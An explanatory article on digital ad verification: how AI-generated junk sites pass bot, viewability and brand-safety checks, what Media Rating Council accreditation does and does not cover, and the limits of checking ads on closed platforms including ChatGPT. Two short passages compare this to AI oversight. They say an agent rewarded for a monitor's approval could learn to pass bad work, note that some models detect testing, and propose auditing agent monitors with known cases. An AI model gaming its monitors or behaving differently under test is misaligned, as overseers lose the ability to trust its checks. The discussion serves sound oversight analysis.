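A vendor checks whether the visitor to an AI-generated junk page is a bot, whether the ads are viewable and whether the content is safe for brands, but not whether the article is true or useful. The visitor is usually a person who clicked on an ad, so the page passes the bot check. A slide show puts a few ads on the screen at a time, so they count as viewable, whereas many readers of a long newspaper article never reach the ads at the bottom. The page also passes the brand safety check, since slop is typically about recipes, hairstyles, travel or parenting. The vendor therefore has no reason to remove the impression from the count,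 and the advertiser pays for it.

PPC Land adds that operators get paid only if the impressions pass verification, so they have good reason to make their pages load fast, offer ad slots that tags can measure, and keep bots away.

### Gamed, or never a measure of quality

Zaneis compared slop to a fake Hermès bag that looks real at first glance. The Alliance for Audited Media (AAM) likewise writes in *What Advertisers and Publishers Should Know about the New Study* (2026) that such content is often "engineered to pass through verification filters". EMARKETER's *AI slop exposes a blind spot in programmatic advertising* instead attributes the problem to the metrics, which don't penalise content of little value to readers. If that is right, operators don't need to design pages to get around the checks.

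For bots and viewability, EMARKETER's reading fits the evidence better. IAS's tool wrongly classified HTTP Archive's bot as human. On slop pages the checks seem mostly to have been right, since people visited and the ads appeared on their screens. This isn't certain, because a site full of bots that vendors can't detect would also show very little invalid traffic. But AutoBait's instructions focus on deceiving readers, for example by requiring photos that don't look AI-generated, and don't mention verification. The closest they come is a line telling the image model to avoid explicit nudity, which would help keep a page brand-safe but may have had another purpose.

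The two readings call for different remedies. A vendor can make a gamed check harder to fool, but making a check stricter may do harm if it measures the wrong thing. Fernandez (2026), in *AI slop takes up to 2.4% of programmatic spend*, points out that on these figures an advertiser who demanded higher viewability would buy more slop.

The premium grade is harder to defend on either reading, because "viewable" is a narrow claim, while a buyer will take "premium" to mean that the space is good. The trade also had plenty of warning. ANA wrote in 2023 that MFA sites score well on measurability, viewability, invalid traffic and brand safety, and that they are generally "designed to fool" buyers. In The Media Leader's *Row over MFA label for publishers hits boiling point*, Travis Lusk of the consultancy Ebiquity says that vendors had been "blessing" these sites for years, and that the sites supply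 a lot of cheap impressions for vendors to charge for.

### The vendors' new filters

Vendors now also sell filters for slop. In December 2024, DoubleVerify launched a tool for avoiding AI-generated websites, which it expanded the following year as AI SlopStopper, available on more than 30 buying platforms (DoubleVerify, 2025). A version for social media followed in April 2026, initially only for YouTube. Its categories rest on DoubleVerify's own definitions, which Google has not reviewed, according to *Introducing DV’s AI SlopStopper for Social, Maximizing Media Quality and Campaign Performance* (2026). IAS released its filter in May 2026, for English-language text on the open web. Channel Factory, a smaller company, sorts content into five tiers, from confirmed slop to fully human work, so that buyers can choose their own cutoff, according to Advanced Television's *Channel Factory launches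 AI Slop Detection* (2026).

Neither DoubleVerify nor IAS published a rate of false alarms or misses with these launches. DoubleVerify says its clients are "fully protected" from AutoBait and similar schemes, but AutoBait is an easy test, since DoubleVerify discovered it. IAS reports that, over four days in May, ads on pages its filter did not flag had a 49% higher "success rate", meaning clicks and conversions (such as purchases) per impression. This suggests that the flagged pages are worse for advertisers, but not that they are slop, because a filter that flagged dull pages written by people could produce the same number.

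Evidence from outside these two companies is thin and indirect. TAG says that the 12% of slop outside the MFA category "escapes current tools", but doesn't say which tools. Its analysis relied on DeepSee and Mobian, whose estimates differ by a factor of nearly two, and Fernandez points out that both also sell into this market. Adalytics' *Are Amazon and other ad tech vendors serving ANA members’ ads* (2024) found hundreds of major brands' ads on MFA sites, including six Charles Schwab ads that DoubleVerify was monitoring on one site. However, that investigation predates the slop filters, and DoubleVerify can monitor an ad without blocking it.

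PPC Land suggests that buyers could look for templated sites themselves, without a vendor's classification. Suppose an advertiser spends $1,000 on the open web, $24 of it on slop, and TAG's rates in the table apply to spending. Templated sites receive $7.20 of the slop money and about $11.70 of the rest. If the advertiser refused all templated sites, it would still buy 70% of the slop, and 62% of the spending it refused would have gone to clean pages. If slop were 1.3% of spending instead of 2.4%, the clean share of the refused spending would rise to three-quarters.

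The filters also have to keep up with a growing number of junk sites. In 2023 the ANA thought 4,500 MFA sites were too many to manage with lists of sites to avoid. DeepSee counted at least 10,000 new slop sites a month in 2025, according to Digiday.

### When the score earns the money

Bot checks and viewability were probably better measures of quality when the easiest ways to cheat were fake visitors and hidden ads. As vendors got better at removing those from the count, it became more attractive to show visible ads to real people on pages that cost almost nothing to make. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it.

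A monitor risks passing bad work whenever it scores a stand-in for what its customer wants, and whoever it watches can see the score and profit from it. An operator who keeps the pages that earn money and drops the rest will end up with pages that pass, even without knowing the rules or meaning to deceive the monitor. Training could have the same effect on an AI agent if developers rewarded it for a monitor's approval, and some AI models can already detect when someone is testing them.

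Keeping the rules secret helps only for a while, because operators learn from each payment what passed. New proxies for quality also stop working as operators adapt. If many buyers refused templated sites, for example, operators could have the AI model vary the design. A check lasts longer if faking a good result is about as hard as earning one. A check on a website might count the readers who come back without an ad to bring them, and a check on an agent that writes software might test the program on cases the agent has never seen.

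## What the industry's certificates cover

DoubleVerify and IAS both tell customers that the Media Rating Council (MRC) has accredited their services. Each accreditation covers a named service within a stated scope, but vendors have often described their services more broadly than their certificates do. Most advertisers can't check a vendor's verdicts themselves, so they may well take accreditation as a sign that the verdicts are right.

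### How the MRC accredits a service

The Media Rating Council (MRC), founded in 1963, is a non-profit association of media companies, advertisers, agencies and trade associations. In April 2025 it was auditing about 110 products. A vendor decides whether to apply and which products to submit. The MRC's *Services Under Review* lists the stages that follow, including a pre-audit, a first full audit, time to correct problems the auditors found, and sometimes further audits.

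Independent accountants carry out the audits every year. According to the Media Rating Council (MRC), they inspect the vendor's code, test its internal controls, analyse its data and run planned test activity through its live systems. The MRC's members then review the results, and its board votes. The accounting firm EY seems to audit both DoubleVerify and IAS, since the MRC copies EY staff on both companies' certificates.

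Many of these members buy or sell the ads that the vendors measure. Their interests differ, because publishers gain when more impressions count and advertisers gain when the vendor removes invalid ones. This probably makes it harder for either side to get a bad service accredited. But many members also rely on the large vendors' numbers, and would find it inconvenient if one of those vendors lost its accreditation.

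The audit findings stay confidential. The public sees a letter listing the accredited metrics and a quarterly list of decisions, often without reasons. Radio Ink's *MRC Revokes Nielsen Audio Accreditation in Seven Markets* reports that the MRC gave no explanation when it withdrew accreditation from some of Nielsen's local radio ratings in 2025. In June 2026 Nielsen, which now owns DoubleVerify, took its radio diary service out of the audits and promised to return within six months.

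Companies can also drop out before they are certified. In January 2026 IAS withdrew two products from the process, one that measures attention and one that measures ads in video games. The Media Rating Council (2026) put this down to the company's "lack of intent to engage in third-party audit". It had used the same words about TikTok a month earlier, in its list for late 2025 (Media Rating Council, 2026). MediaPost's *Meta Loses MRC Accreditation For Instagram, Facebook Feeds* reports that Meta won its brand safety accreditation in June 2025 and told the MRC three months later that it was leaving the annual audits. A product without a certificate may have failed an audit, but its maker may also have dropped out or never applied.

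The certificates state that the vendor's metrics comply with the industry's standards and with the procedures the vendor described in a questionnaire and its manuals. Those for DoubleVerify and IAS contain no error rates, so an advertiser can learn from them that the vendor follows an approved method, but not how often the method gives the wrong answer.

### Sites, pages and pictures

A vendor can give every page on a site the same rating or rate each page separately. Suppose a vendor has rated a fan site for a television series as harmless entertainment. If a user adds a violent page overnight, that page has the site's rating until the vendor crawls it. Rating pages separately avoids this but takes more work, because the vendor has to visit every page and return when it changes.

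The MRC gives "property-level" accreditation to services that judge text, whether they assess a whole site, an app or a single page. These services follow the 2012 guidelines on ad verification, and may not analyse the photograph above an article. For "content-level" accreditation, a service must also analyse images, video and audio, under a supplement that the MRC published in 2018. PPC Land reports that the 30-page supplement requires vendors to test their classifiers on data that they didn't use for training, and to train and supervise their human reviewers.

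Coverage varies by vendor and language. In October 2024 the Media Rating Council (2024) renewed IAS's property-level accreditation for English-language pages on websites, but not for apps or any other language. The certificate that the Media Rating Council (2026) issued to DoubleVerify in April 2026 is broader. It covers websites, apps and internet-connected television, and includes page-level ratings in English and French. In Afrikaans it covers only whole domains, and in Breton only "binary classification", presumably a yes or no.

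Neither vendor's certificate covers content-level brand safety. The MRC's published decisions for the first half of 2026 include only two companies with that accreditation, Google and a smaller firm called Zefr, and both accreditations cover videos on YouTube.

### Harmful pages on a fan site

In August 2024 Adalytics reported that ads from Procter & Gamble, Microsoft, Disney and many other brands had run on pages with violent, pornographic or racist titles. The pages were on Fandom, a platform where users write encyclopedias about films, games and other subjects. Adalytics began investigating after a multinational company asked it to review where its ads were running. The company was paying for pre-bid filtering, keyword blocking and post-serve checks. Its agency, its demand-side platform (DSP) and its verification vendor had all told it that its campaigns were 100% brand safe.

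That score may only show that the vendor's filter and its report agreed. When both use the same ratings, the report can come out at 100% no matter how many bad pages the vendor misjudged.

Many of the ads contained code from DoubleVerify or IAS. As Adalytics acknowledged, the code might have been there to measure viewability or detect fraud, so its presence doesn't prove that either company had approved the page. Some of the code included labels that named brand safety products, but, as in the dispute over bots, such labels don't prove that the advertiser bought the product. Several brands gave Adalytics better evidence by confirming that they were paying for brand safety technology. Fandom also appeared to be running both vendors' publisher tools on these pages before each auction.

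Some of the examples are debatable, such as encyclopedia entries on crimes and wartime atrocities, which an advertiser might accept as educational. Adalytics asked marketers at several large brands which pages they would refuse, but acknowledged that these marketers might not speak for everyone. It did not estimate how many ads had run on such pages. Still, any sensible reading of the industry's floor would rule out ads on a page with a racist slur as its title.

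A service that reads text should notice a slur in a page's title, so the limits of property-level checking don't excuse these placements. IAS was accredited for this kind of check. DoubleVerify's website described its own accreditation as covering "property-level brand safety and suitability", and noted that this applied to "certain metrics only". The vendors may have misjudged the pages or applied Fandom's general rating to them, or some advertisers may have chosen settings that allowed them. Advertisers couldn't easily investigate because, as one marketer told Adalytics, none of the platforms the marketer's company used reported individual page addresses as standard.

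The MRC renewed IAS's accreditation two months after the report and DoubleVerify's a month later. Its audits are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone tested the Fandom pages. In April 2025 the MRC wrote that it had reviewed several Adalytics reports over the years. It credited them with encouraging rigour and transparency, but said they often had "little real impact" on its own requirements or processes.

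Both vendors also held a "Brand Safety Certified" seal from the Trustworthy Accountability Group (TAG). Under TAG's guidelines for the seal, as Adalytics quotes them, ads "may not be displayed in association with" any content on the floor. This is a promise about results, which the MRC's certificates don't make. A verification vendor can't keep that promise, because the advertiser chooses the settings and the DSP places the bid.

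### The senators' letters

In early 2025, Adalytics reported that major companies' ads had appeared on an image-sharing site known to have hosted child sexual abuse material. Marketing Brew's *Legislators ask DoubleVerify, IAS for answers after new report* (2025) attributes the finding that the site had hosted this material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US organisation that collects reports of it. On February 7, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Amazon, Google, DoubleVerify, IAS, the MRC and TAG, according to MLex's *US senators probe tech firms after report of ads placed on websites* (2025).

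Digiday reports that the senators asked how much DoubleVerify and IAS had earned from ads on the site and how the two companies vetted the places where ads ran. In their letter to DoubleVerify, which Senator Blackburn's office published, they also asked how many pages the company had reported to NCMEC since 2021.

In their letter to the MRC, the senators accused it of failing to enforce its standards and wrote that vendors had used their accreditation "to evade scrutiny for their failures" (Senator Blackburn's office, 2025). They gave it a week to say whether it would review the two companies' status, what would lead it to revoke an accreditation, and how many it had revoked.

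DoubleVerify replied in a blog post, quoted in AdExchanger's *Lawmakers demand answers from ad tech vendors allegedly monetizing CSAM*, that the number of its customers' ads on the site was "very small" and that the vast majority had appeared beside neutral content, largely because of its pre-bid controls. Integral Ad Science (IAS) wrote in *IAS unwavering commitment to foster a safe digital advertising ecosystem* that it had responded to the senators. If the MRC answered, its answer does not seem to be public. Two months later, it partly addressed the senators' question about whether vendors may keep their fees for measuring ads on illegal sites, writing in its statement on bots that it sets no rules about billing.

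DoubleVerify's reply would reassure an advertiser that worried only about what appeared next to its ad. It doesn't address the senators' main complaint, which was that the ads funded the site. The site's owner earns just as much from an ad beside a harmless holiday photo as from an ad beside anything else. To avoid funding the site, an advertiser would have to block the whole site, which requires no image analysis.

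That decision may be difficult because any service that lets strangers upload pictures risks hosting illegal ones. A vendor could reasonably check how quickly the owner removes them before condemning the whole site. But the senators traced the site's record in NCMEC's published data back to 2021, so the vendors had several years to consider it.

The senators quoted the MRC's 2018 supplement, which tells vendors to check sites against lists of known illegal operators and report any new ones to the authorities. This was probably the wrong document, because it applies to content-level services and both vendors held only property-level accreditation. Neither vendor's certificate mentions the supplement. The Media Rating Council (2025) noted in DoubleVerify's next certificate that it had renewed the company's property-level accreditation in November 2024. The MRC could therefore have accurately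 told the senators that it had never accredited either vendor under the supplement, but few advertisers who read that a vendor was accredited for ad verification would have guessed this.

### Products without a certificate

The MRC had already seen how easily people misread its approvals. In 2023 there was a dispute over Google's accreditation for brand safety on YouTube, which did not cover the outside sites where Google also places video ads. The MRC had thought this limit was obvious. "We have realized we need to be more explicit", one of its executives wrote in a statement that Digiday verified. According to Adalytics' *Responses to inquiries with the Media Rating Council*, accredited companies were then "free to share" the letters that set out the scope of their accreditation. The MRC now publishes these letters on its website, so customers no longer depend on the vendor for the list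 of accredited metrics.

In April 2025, while defending the vendors in the bot dispute, the MRC listed several products it had not accredited, including IAS's pre-bid bot detection, the tools that IAS and DoubleVerify supply to publishers, and DoubleVerify's ad targeting product, Scibids. IAS did have accreditation for removing bots from the count after an ad had run. An advertiser that knew this and bought the pre-bid filter might have assumed that auditors had examined the filter too. In his request to the FTC, Senator Warner asked whether vendors had claimed in their marketing to filter out bots in real time (Senator Warner's office, 2025).

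IAS had its filter audited, and the Media Rating Council (MRC) accredited it in June 2026. The certificate, issued in July, covers lists of suspicious internet addresses and user agents (Media Rating Council, 2026). The MRC audits whether such lists are accurate and available, but not whether a demand-side platform (DSP) uses them, and some DSPs can't filter by user agent.

### The rule on "brand safety"

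On October 18, 2025, the MRC told vendors with only property-level accreditation to stop using the term "brand safety" for the accredited services, including in product and metric names (Ivie, Torrieri and colleagues, 2025, *Policy for Property-Level Ad Verification Representations*). Vendors had six months to comply, after which the MRC would not continue the accreditation of any that still used the term. They could keep using "brand suitability", with disclaimers.

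The MRC's two main reasons were that customers were confused about what its accreditations meant and that vendors often presented text-based services as brand safety, a term the 2012 guidelines never use. In addition, few vendors had built content-level services since 2018, and even fewer had passed an audit. A vendor that can sell a text check as brand safety has less reason to pay for the harder analysis of images and video. The policy doesn't mention the senators, who had complained eight months earlier that the scope of the accreditations was unclear.

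The MRC was partly responsible for the confusion. Its October 2024 certificate for IAS listed "Brand Safety Risk Ads" and "Total Eligible Ads for Brand Safety" among the accredited metrics, although the service worked only at the property level. An advertiser who checked the certificate would have found the MRC itself using the term "brand safety".

The policy also requires vendors to tell their users more about how property-level services work. They must disclose:

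- that the service ignores images, video and audio
- when an unrated page takes on its site's rating
- how often they crawl pages and how long they keep a rating
- what errors they know of in their classifications
- whether they judge apps by their app store descriptions

These disclosures may help advertisers more than the name change does. An advertiser that knew how often pages inherit their site's rating could have asked better questions about Fandom. But vendors only have to give this information to their users, so publishers and outside researchers may never see it.

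The MRC also said it would refuse new property-level services unless the vendor firmly committed to developing content-level ones. It planned to ask its board whether to require content-level checking for all accredited ad verification, but set no date.

### After the grace period

DoubleVerify kept its property-level accreditation after the six months ended on April 18, 2026. Its certificate of April 13 still included metrics called "Brand Safe Ads" and "Brand Safety Floor Incidents", the same names as in the previous June. The company had five days left to change them, so the certificate can't show whether it did. On April 23, Advanced Television (2026) quoted Ivie congratulating DoubleVerify on its "continued accreditation of Property Level Ad Verification and Attention". So either the company satisfied the MRC in time or the MRC applied its rule less strictly than written. In an undated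 fact sheet, DoubleVerify does draw the distinction, noting that "property-level brand suitability" does not refer to content-level brand safety.

IAS no longer has accreditation for this work. In its second-quarter decisions, the Media Rating Council (2026) renewed accreditation for IAS's main measurement service "excluding Ad verification". The July certificate omits the property-level service and all the metrics with "brand safety" in their names. The MRC gave no reason. IAS may have withdrawn the service rather than rename it, as it withdrew two other products in January, or the auditors may have found a problem.

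| Service | Early 2025 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IAS, text checks of sites and pages | Accredited, English only | Not on the certificate |
| IAS, pre-bid bot detection | Not accredited | Accredited |
| DoubleVerify, text checks of sites and pages | Accredited | Accredited |
| Either vendor, checks of images, video and audio | Not on the certificate | Not on the certificate |

An advertiser that chose IAS in early 2025 because of its accreditation had audited protection against unsuitable pages but not against bots. It would now have the reverse, though the product itself may not have changed.

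### What an audit can promise

In its defence, the MRC says an audit shows whether a vendor's process is sound but can't guarantee that each verdict is correct. It says it seeks "reasonable assurance" by testing how vendors treat live traffic, rather than by checking each disputed ad. It also says no vendor could catch every disguised bot, so it requires vendors to assess each kind of risk and develop ways to control it.

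This is a fair defence against isolated mistakes. Auditors also see code and internal data that outsiders can't, and their work has some effect. For example, the MRC renewed one part of DoubleVerify's accreditation only "following remediation efforts", according to the company's June 2025 certificate. The public doesn't know what the problem was, but somebody found it and DoubleVerify had to fix it.

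Even a perfect audit result leaves room for a great many errors. Suppose that auditors check 3,000 verdicts at random and find no mistakes. If the true error rate were 0.1%, the chance of such a clean result would be

0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05

so the auditors could be about 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. That sounds excellent. But 0.1% of the roughly 26 billion ads that DoubleVerify measures in a day is 26 million ads.

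Random checks are even less useful for catching rare, serious failures. If one ad in ten million ran on a site that hosts illegal material, a sample of 3,000 would have only a 0.03% chance of including one, although 2,600 such ads would run every day. A vendor could pass every annual audit without the auditors seeing the failure that would most alarm its customers.

The defence is weakest when the right answer is already known. Auditors don't need a statistical sample to find out whether a vendor recognises a bot on the industry's list or a slur in a page's title. They can test the vendor on known cases and expect it to catch all of them. The MRC's audits already cover the list of known bots. The MRC could extend them to sites with a documented record of illegal material, and publish how many each vendor missed.

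An auditor of AI agent monitors could likewise replay known cases of misbehaviour and report how many the monitor caught. The certificate would also have to state what the monitor can access. If the monitor reads an agent's messages but not the files the agent changes, customers told only that it is accredited will probably assume it checks both.

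## Checking ads on platforms that control the data

On the open web, a verification vendor gathers much of its evidence itself, with its tag and crawler. YouTube, Facebook and ChatGPT are closed platforms, where one company hosts the content, runs the auction, places the ad and keeps the records. A vendor there mostly has to rely on the data the platform sends.

The vendor can still judge that material with its own categories and classifier, but it can't tell whether the platform's records are complete or correct. If the platform leaves out a batch of ads, or names the wrong video for one of them, the vendor's report will be wrong even if its classifier makes no mistakes. An advertiser could catch some omissions by comparing the number of ads in the report with the number on its bill, but that won't reveal a wrong video, and both numbers come from the platform.

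Some closed platforms are easier to check than others, because outsiders can at least look at the content:

| Where the ad runs | Can an outsider see the content? | Who records which ad ran beside it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web page | Usually | The vendor's tag, if the advertiser uses one |
| YouTube video | Yes, if the video is public | Google |
| Social media feed | Public posts, but not which ones a user saw around the ad | The platform |
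| ChatGPT conversation | No | OpenAI |

### What auditors had examined on YouTube

In mid-2023 Adalytics alleged that many ads sold as skippable YouTube videos had instead run small and muted on outside websites and apps, which Google calls its video partners. Google called Adalytics unreliable and pointed out that DoubleVerify, IAS and Oracle's Moat could verify viewability and invalid traffic on those sites. It said IAS would soon measure brand safety there too. The vendors did this checking through Ads Data Hub, a Google system that lets outside companies analyse Google's ad records without seeing individual users' data.

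Ron Pinelli, an executive at the Media Rating Council (MRC), then listed what the MRC had and had not audited, as reported in Digiday's *The Media Rating Council is angling for better clarity*. Google's own brand safety accreditation covered only YouTube and excluded its live streams, its children's service and the large ad at the top of its home page. No outside company was accredited for brand safety on any part of Google. The MRC had accredited the way Google measures ads and passes the data on. It had also audited how DoubleVerify and Moat turned those data into reports, but had not begun its audit of IAS.

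Pinelli said the MRC did not consider such reports "direct independent measurement". In its accreditation letters, the MRC calls them "independent third-party calculation and reporting", which means that the vendor calculates the results from data Google supplies. Google told Digiday it had never claimed the MRC had accredited outside companies to measure the partner sites. That may be true, but an advertiser who read Google's assurances about "independent, third-party verification" would probably not have expected the vendor to be working from Google's records.

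This arrangement can still be trustworthy if auditors check both the data Google supplies and what the vendor does with it. Unlike the vendor, auditors can look inside Google's systems for missing or wrong records. As of 2023, they had done both checks for viewability and invalid traffic at two vendors, but not for brand safety at any vendor.

Zefr, which classifies online videos, partly closed that gap in March 2026, when it became the first outside company that the MRC accredited to label individual YouTube videos and report on them. George Ivie, who runs the MRC, limited the accreditation to "the submitted inventory and environments", so it covers only the parts of YouTube that Zefr put forward.

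Zefr's labels are easier to dispute than most verdicts on a closed platform, because anyone can watch the video and another vendor can rate it. But the public can't check which ads ran with which videos. Ivie described Zefr's service as a "third-party platform integration", which suggests that this information still comes from Google.

### Meta leaves the brand safety audits

Meta's withdrawal from the MRC's brand safety audits became public in October 2025. The withdrawal ended the accreditation Meta had won that June for the Facebook and Instagram feeds, and an older one for Facebook videos that carry ads. According to eMarketer's *Meta withdraws from Media Rating Council brand safety audits*, a Meta spokesperson said that advertisers valued third-party validation, and that Meta had therefore asked the MRC to prioritise an audit of third-party brand safety measurement.

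Meta's reason has some merit, since even an audited rating is the platform's judgement of its own content, and an advertiser may well prefer an outsider's. But it doesn't explain why Meta had to give up one audit to get the other. Google kept its own accreditation for YouTube while Zefr, an outsider, got one too, so an advertiser there can compare two audited ratings.

Meta's advertisers do have outside reports. In July 2025 DoubleVerify began reporting on 30 categories of content in Facebook and Instagram feeds and in Reels, Meta's short videos (*DV Expands AI-Powered Brand Suitability Measurement Coverage Across Meta’s Feeds and Reels*, 2025). It designed the categories to match the controls it sells for avoiding unsuitable content, so here too the same vendor may both filter the ads and grade the result. In October 2025 DoubleVerify (2025) extended its reports to Threads, Meta's newest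 platform.

However, neither DoubleVerify nor IAS had content-level accreditation by mid-2026, so Meta's advertisers went from an audited rating by the platform to unaudited ratings by outsiders. According to eMarketer, Meta kept its accreditation for counting display ads, measuring video viewability and detecting sophisticated invalid traffic. Auditors still check whether a person could have seen an ad on Facebook, but they don't check how Meta judges the post above it.

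Platforms also have some say over who checks them. An advertiser can hire any vendor to check its ads on the open web by attaching the vendor's tag, but a vendor needs the platform's cooperation to check ads on a closed platform. IAS announced one such arrangement under the headline "TikTok Selects IAS". A vendor that depends on a platform's cooperation has a reason not to embarrass it, although these deals alone don't show that any vendor has softened a report.

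### How a platform can be 99% safe

Vendors commonly report that 99% or more of the ads they measured on a social platform ran beside safe content. They calculate the rate roughly like this:

safe rate = measured ads that the vendor did not flag / all measured ads

The denominator leaves out every ad that the vendor didn't measure. Before October 2025, for example, DoubleVerify's suitability rate for Meta could not have included Threads. The company launched suitability reports for YouTube's audio ad campaigns only in June 2026 (DoubleVerify, 2026). Vendors tend to add newer formats last, and those formats may not be as safe as the ones already counted.

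Unsuitable placements that the vendor misses also count as safe. Suppose an advertiser buys 10 million ads and the platform sends usable records for 8 million of them. The vendor flags 40,000 as unsuitable, so it reports a safe rate of 99.5%. If it recognises only one unsuitable placement in four, there were 160,000 among the measured ads, and their safe rate should be 98%. If 5% of the 2 million unmeasured ads also ran beside unsuitable content, the total rises to 260,000 and the safe rate for the whole campaign falls to 97.4%, but the advertiser still sees 99.5%.

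The score is high mostly because most content is harmless. If 1% of posts on a platform were unsuitable, a vendor that never flagged anything would report that 100% of ads appeared next to suitable posts, and it would be right about 99% of them.

The rate also depends on what the vendor judges. IAS checks ads across 380,000 apps on Pangle, TikTok's ad network for other companies' apps. IAS says it verifies that the ads appear alongside "brand-safe mobile apps". Judging a whole app, like rating a whole site, can miss a single bad conversation in an otherwise acceptable app.

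### Ads inside ChatGPT

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026, and has since expanded them to countries including Britain, Brazil and Japan. The ads appear below the chatbot's answers for adults on the free and low-cost Go plans. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) puts ChatGPT's audience at 1.2 billion people a week, though many don't see ads.

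OpenAI controls almost every step that separate companies handle on the open web. A custom language model interprets the conversation, runs the auction and places the ad, according to Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026). Advertisers can also set budgets and place bids through software from two outside companies, but OpenAI's own ad system keeps control, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*. OpenAI also supplies the code that advertisers put on their websites to record purchases. Jai Amin of the agency Jellyfish said "you can't do it yourself" in Digiday's *OpenAI opens up ChatGPT ads manager to the U.S*.

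OpenAI's software also writes most of the content around the ad. *The AI Chat Ad Frontier*, a guest column in AdExchanger, points out that if the chatbot gives a false answer, the brand advertised below it may seem to endorse the mistake. The column suggests that advertisers might want to withhold ads when the model's confidence in its answer is low. A vendor could recognise a sensitive topic by reading the finished conversation, but it would need OpenAI's help to learn how confident the model was.

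OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), last updated on November 20, rule out ads in conversations that are unsafe for brands, such as those about weapons, terrorism or political campaigning. They also rule out ads when the user is vulnerable, such as someone grieving, in serious debt or emotionally dependent on the chatbot. A passing reference to one of these subjects doesn't necessarily rule out an ad, and calling a request fiction doesn't automatically make it acceptable. Most reviews of ads and advertisers are automated, with some human oversight.

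Deciding whether a conversation fits these rules takes more judgement than matching a word, so mistakes are likely in both directions. The rules also seem to have changed. OpenAI wrote in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (February 2026) that ads could not appear near subjects "like health, mental health or politics". The more specific November policy excludes political advocacy and sensitive health conditions that affect the user or someone close to them. Ads might now be allowed near a general question about vitamins or how a parliament works. A vendor that compares results over time will need to say which version of the rules it tested.

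Advertisers can do little checking themselves. They can supply "context hints" about the conversations they want, and some can use Negative Phrases, which seem to be ChatGPT's version of a keyword blocklist. But advertisers never see the conversations, so they can't tell whether a phrase kept their ads out of unsuitable conversations or suitable ones. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, they get totals for views, clicks, spending and conversions. They can also tag their web links and count the visitors who arrive. That count can differ from OpenAI's because the crawlers OpenAI uses to review ads may follow the same links and look like paid visits, although OpenAI doesn't charge for them.

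### What the two vendors have agreed to check

On October 5, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was developing "brand suitability evaluation pilots" with DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science (IAS). IAS announced the same day that it was already supplying reports to a select group of advertisers. The reports are meant to help advertisers see how ads in ChatGPT fit IAS's categories, compare ChatGPT with other places to advertise, and track quality over time. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT Ads gains IAS brand safety measurement in closed pilot*, notes that IAS did not name the advertisers or say how many there were, what the service costs, when it started or when others can join.

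IAS also didn't explain its method. Rijo found nothing in the announcement to show whether IAS would receive records of real placements from OpenAI, run its own code in ChatGPT or sample conversations in some other way. The best clue is a statement by Lidiane Jones, the chief executive of IAS, quoted in *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), that IAS would assess OpenAI's safeguards "across a broad and evolving range of scenarios" while preserving the privacy of real conversations. This sounds as though IAS will test the system with conversations written for the purpose. If so, its reports will describe how OpenAI's safeguards behave in general but won't show an advertiser where its own ads ran.

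Less is known about DoubleVerify's part. Its suitability pilot was still in development in October, according to Rijo's *Weight Watchers' ChatGPT Ads CPA ran 15.3% below benchmark, DV says* (2026). DoubleVerify had already started measuring how ads in ChatGPT contribute to sales. In its first published result, it reported that WeightWatchers paid 15.3% less to win a customer through ChatGPT than its usual benchmark, but did not disclose how much WeightWatchers spent, over what period, or how many customers it won. Advertisers would learn very little from a safe rate published with the same omissions.

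### Why OpenAI can't simply share the conversations

OpenAI has promised users that advertisers will not have access to their chats, chat history, memories or personal details. People ask ChatGPT about illnesses, debts and failing marriages, often under an account with their name on it. A vendor that received these conversations could judge the ads beside them much better, but it would also hold a large store of private information that someone could steal, misuse or demand in a lawsuit. Very few users would expect a company that works for advertisers to have their conversations.

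A vendor's tag inside the chat would be risky too, because code that can read the page around an ad could also read the conversation. A study by IMDEA, a Spanish research institute, found that six of nine AI chatbots passed chat titles or links to trackers (Rijo, *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers*, 2026). When users rejected cookies, 80.8% of the third-party services stayed active. These services were not necessarily verification tags, but a platform has good reason to be wary of letting more companies run code there.

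The same restrictions protect OpenAI from embarrassment, since nobody outside the company can find an ad beside a conversation about suicide unless the user shares it. Users can report ads, and OpenAI says it investigates those that may have been misplaced and responds according to severity. OpenAI decides what to publish about them. It has sound privacy reasons for the restrictions, but those reasons don't require it to keep the number of misplaced ads secret.

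### Testing with invented conversations

Invented conversations would avoid the privacy problem, and the tester would know the right answers in advance, as in tests with known bots. IAS could write a thousand conversations in which a user mentions a bereavement, openly in some and in passing in others, and count how often an ad appears.

The test would give a miss rate, but an advertiser also wants to know how many of its ads end up in bad places, and that depends on what people really talk about. Suppose the safeguards wrongly allow ads in 2% of unsuitable conversations and never block a suitable one. If 5% of real conversations are unsuitable, then a million conversations include 50,000 unsuitable ones, of which 1,000 could carry an ad, along with the 950,000 suitable ones. The misplaced share is

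1,000 / 951,000 ≈ 0.1%

If 20% of conversations are unsuitable, the share is 4,000 / 804,000, or about 0.5%. IAS could measure the 2%, but OpenAI would have to supply the 5% or the 20%. The 2% also applies only if the invented conversations resemble real ones.

IAS may find it hard to test ChatGPT's ads under realistic conditions. When personalisation is on, OpenAI chooses ads partly from a user's past chats, and a new test account has none. A person who has discussed a divorce with ChatGPT for months may reveal distress in a short remark that someone writing a test script would not think to include. IAS would also need accounts that OpenAI can't identify as tests, because otherwise advertisers would have to trust that OpenAI treats them like any others.

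Outsiders can do a simple version of this without anyone's permission. *Our Early View of ChatGPT Ads* describes how the marketing agency Seer Interactive couldn't see which questions led to ads in ChatGPT until the ads began to appear in the tool it uses to track AI answers. Seer wanted to know about competitors and sales, but a researcher could ask ChatGPT sensitive questions in the same way and publish both the questions and the ads. Others could then repeat the test, which they can't do with a vendor's confidential report.

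To measure real conversations, OpenAI could run a vendor's classifier inside its own systems, on a random sample of chats in which ads appeared, and release only the totals, so the vendor's staff would never read a chat. Google's Ads Data Hub already works similarly. Someone would have to confirm that the sample was random and complete, and the MRC's audit of the data Google sends to vendors suggests that this is feasible. Alternatively, a vendor could recruit volunteers to share their chats, as Nielsen has long recruited households to measure television audiences, but the volunteers would probably hold back the conversations that matter most.

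### What these checks leave out

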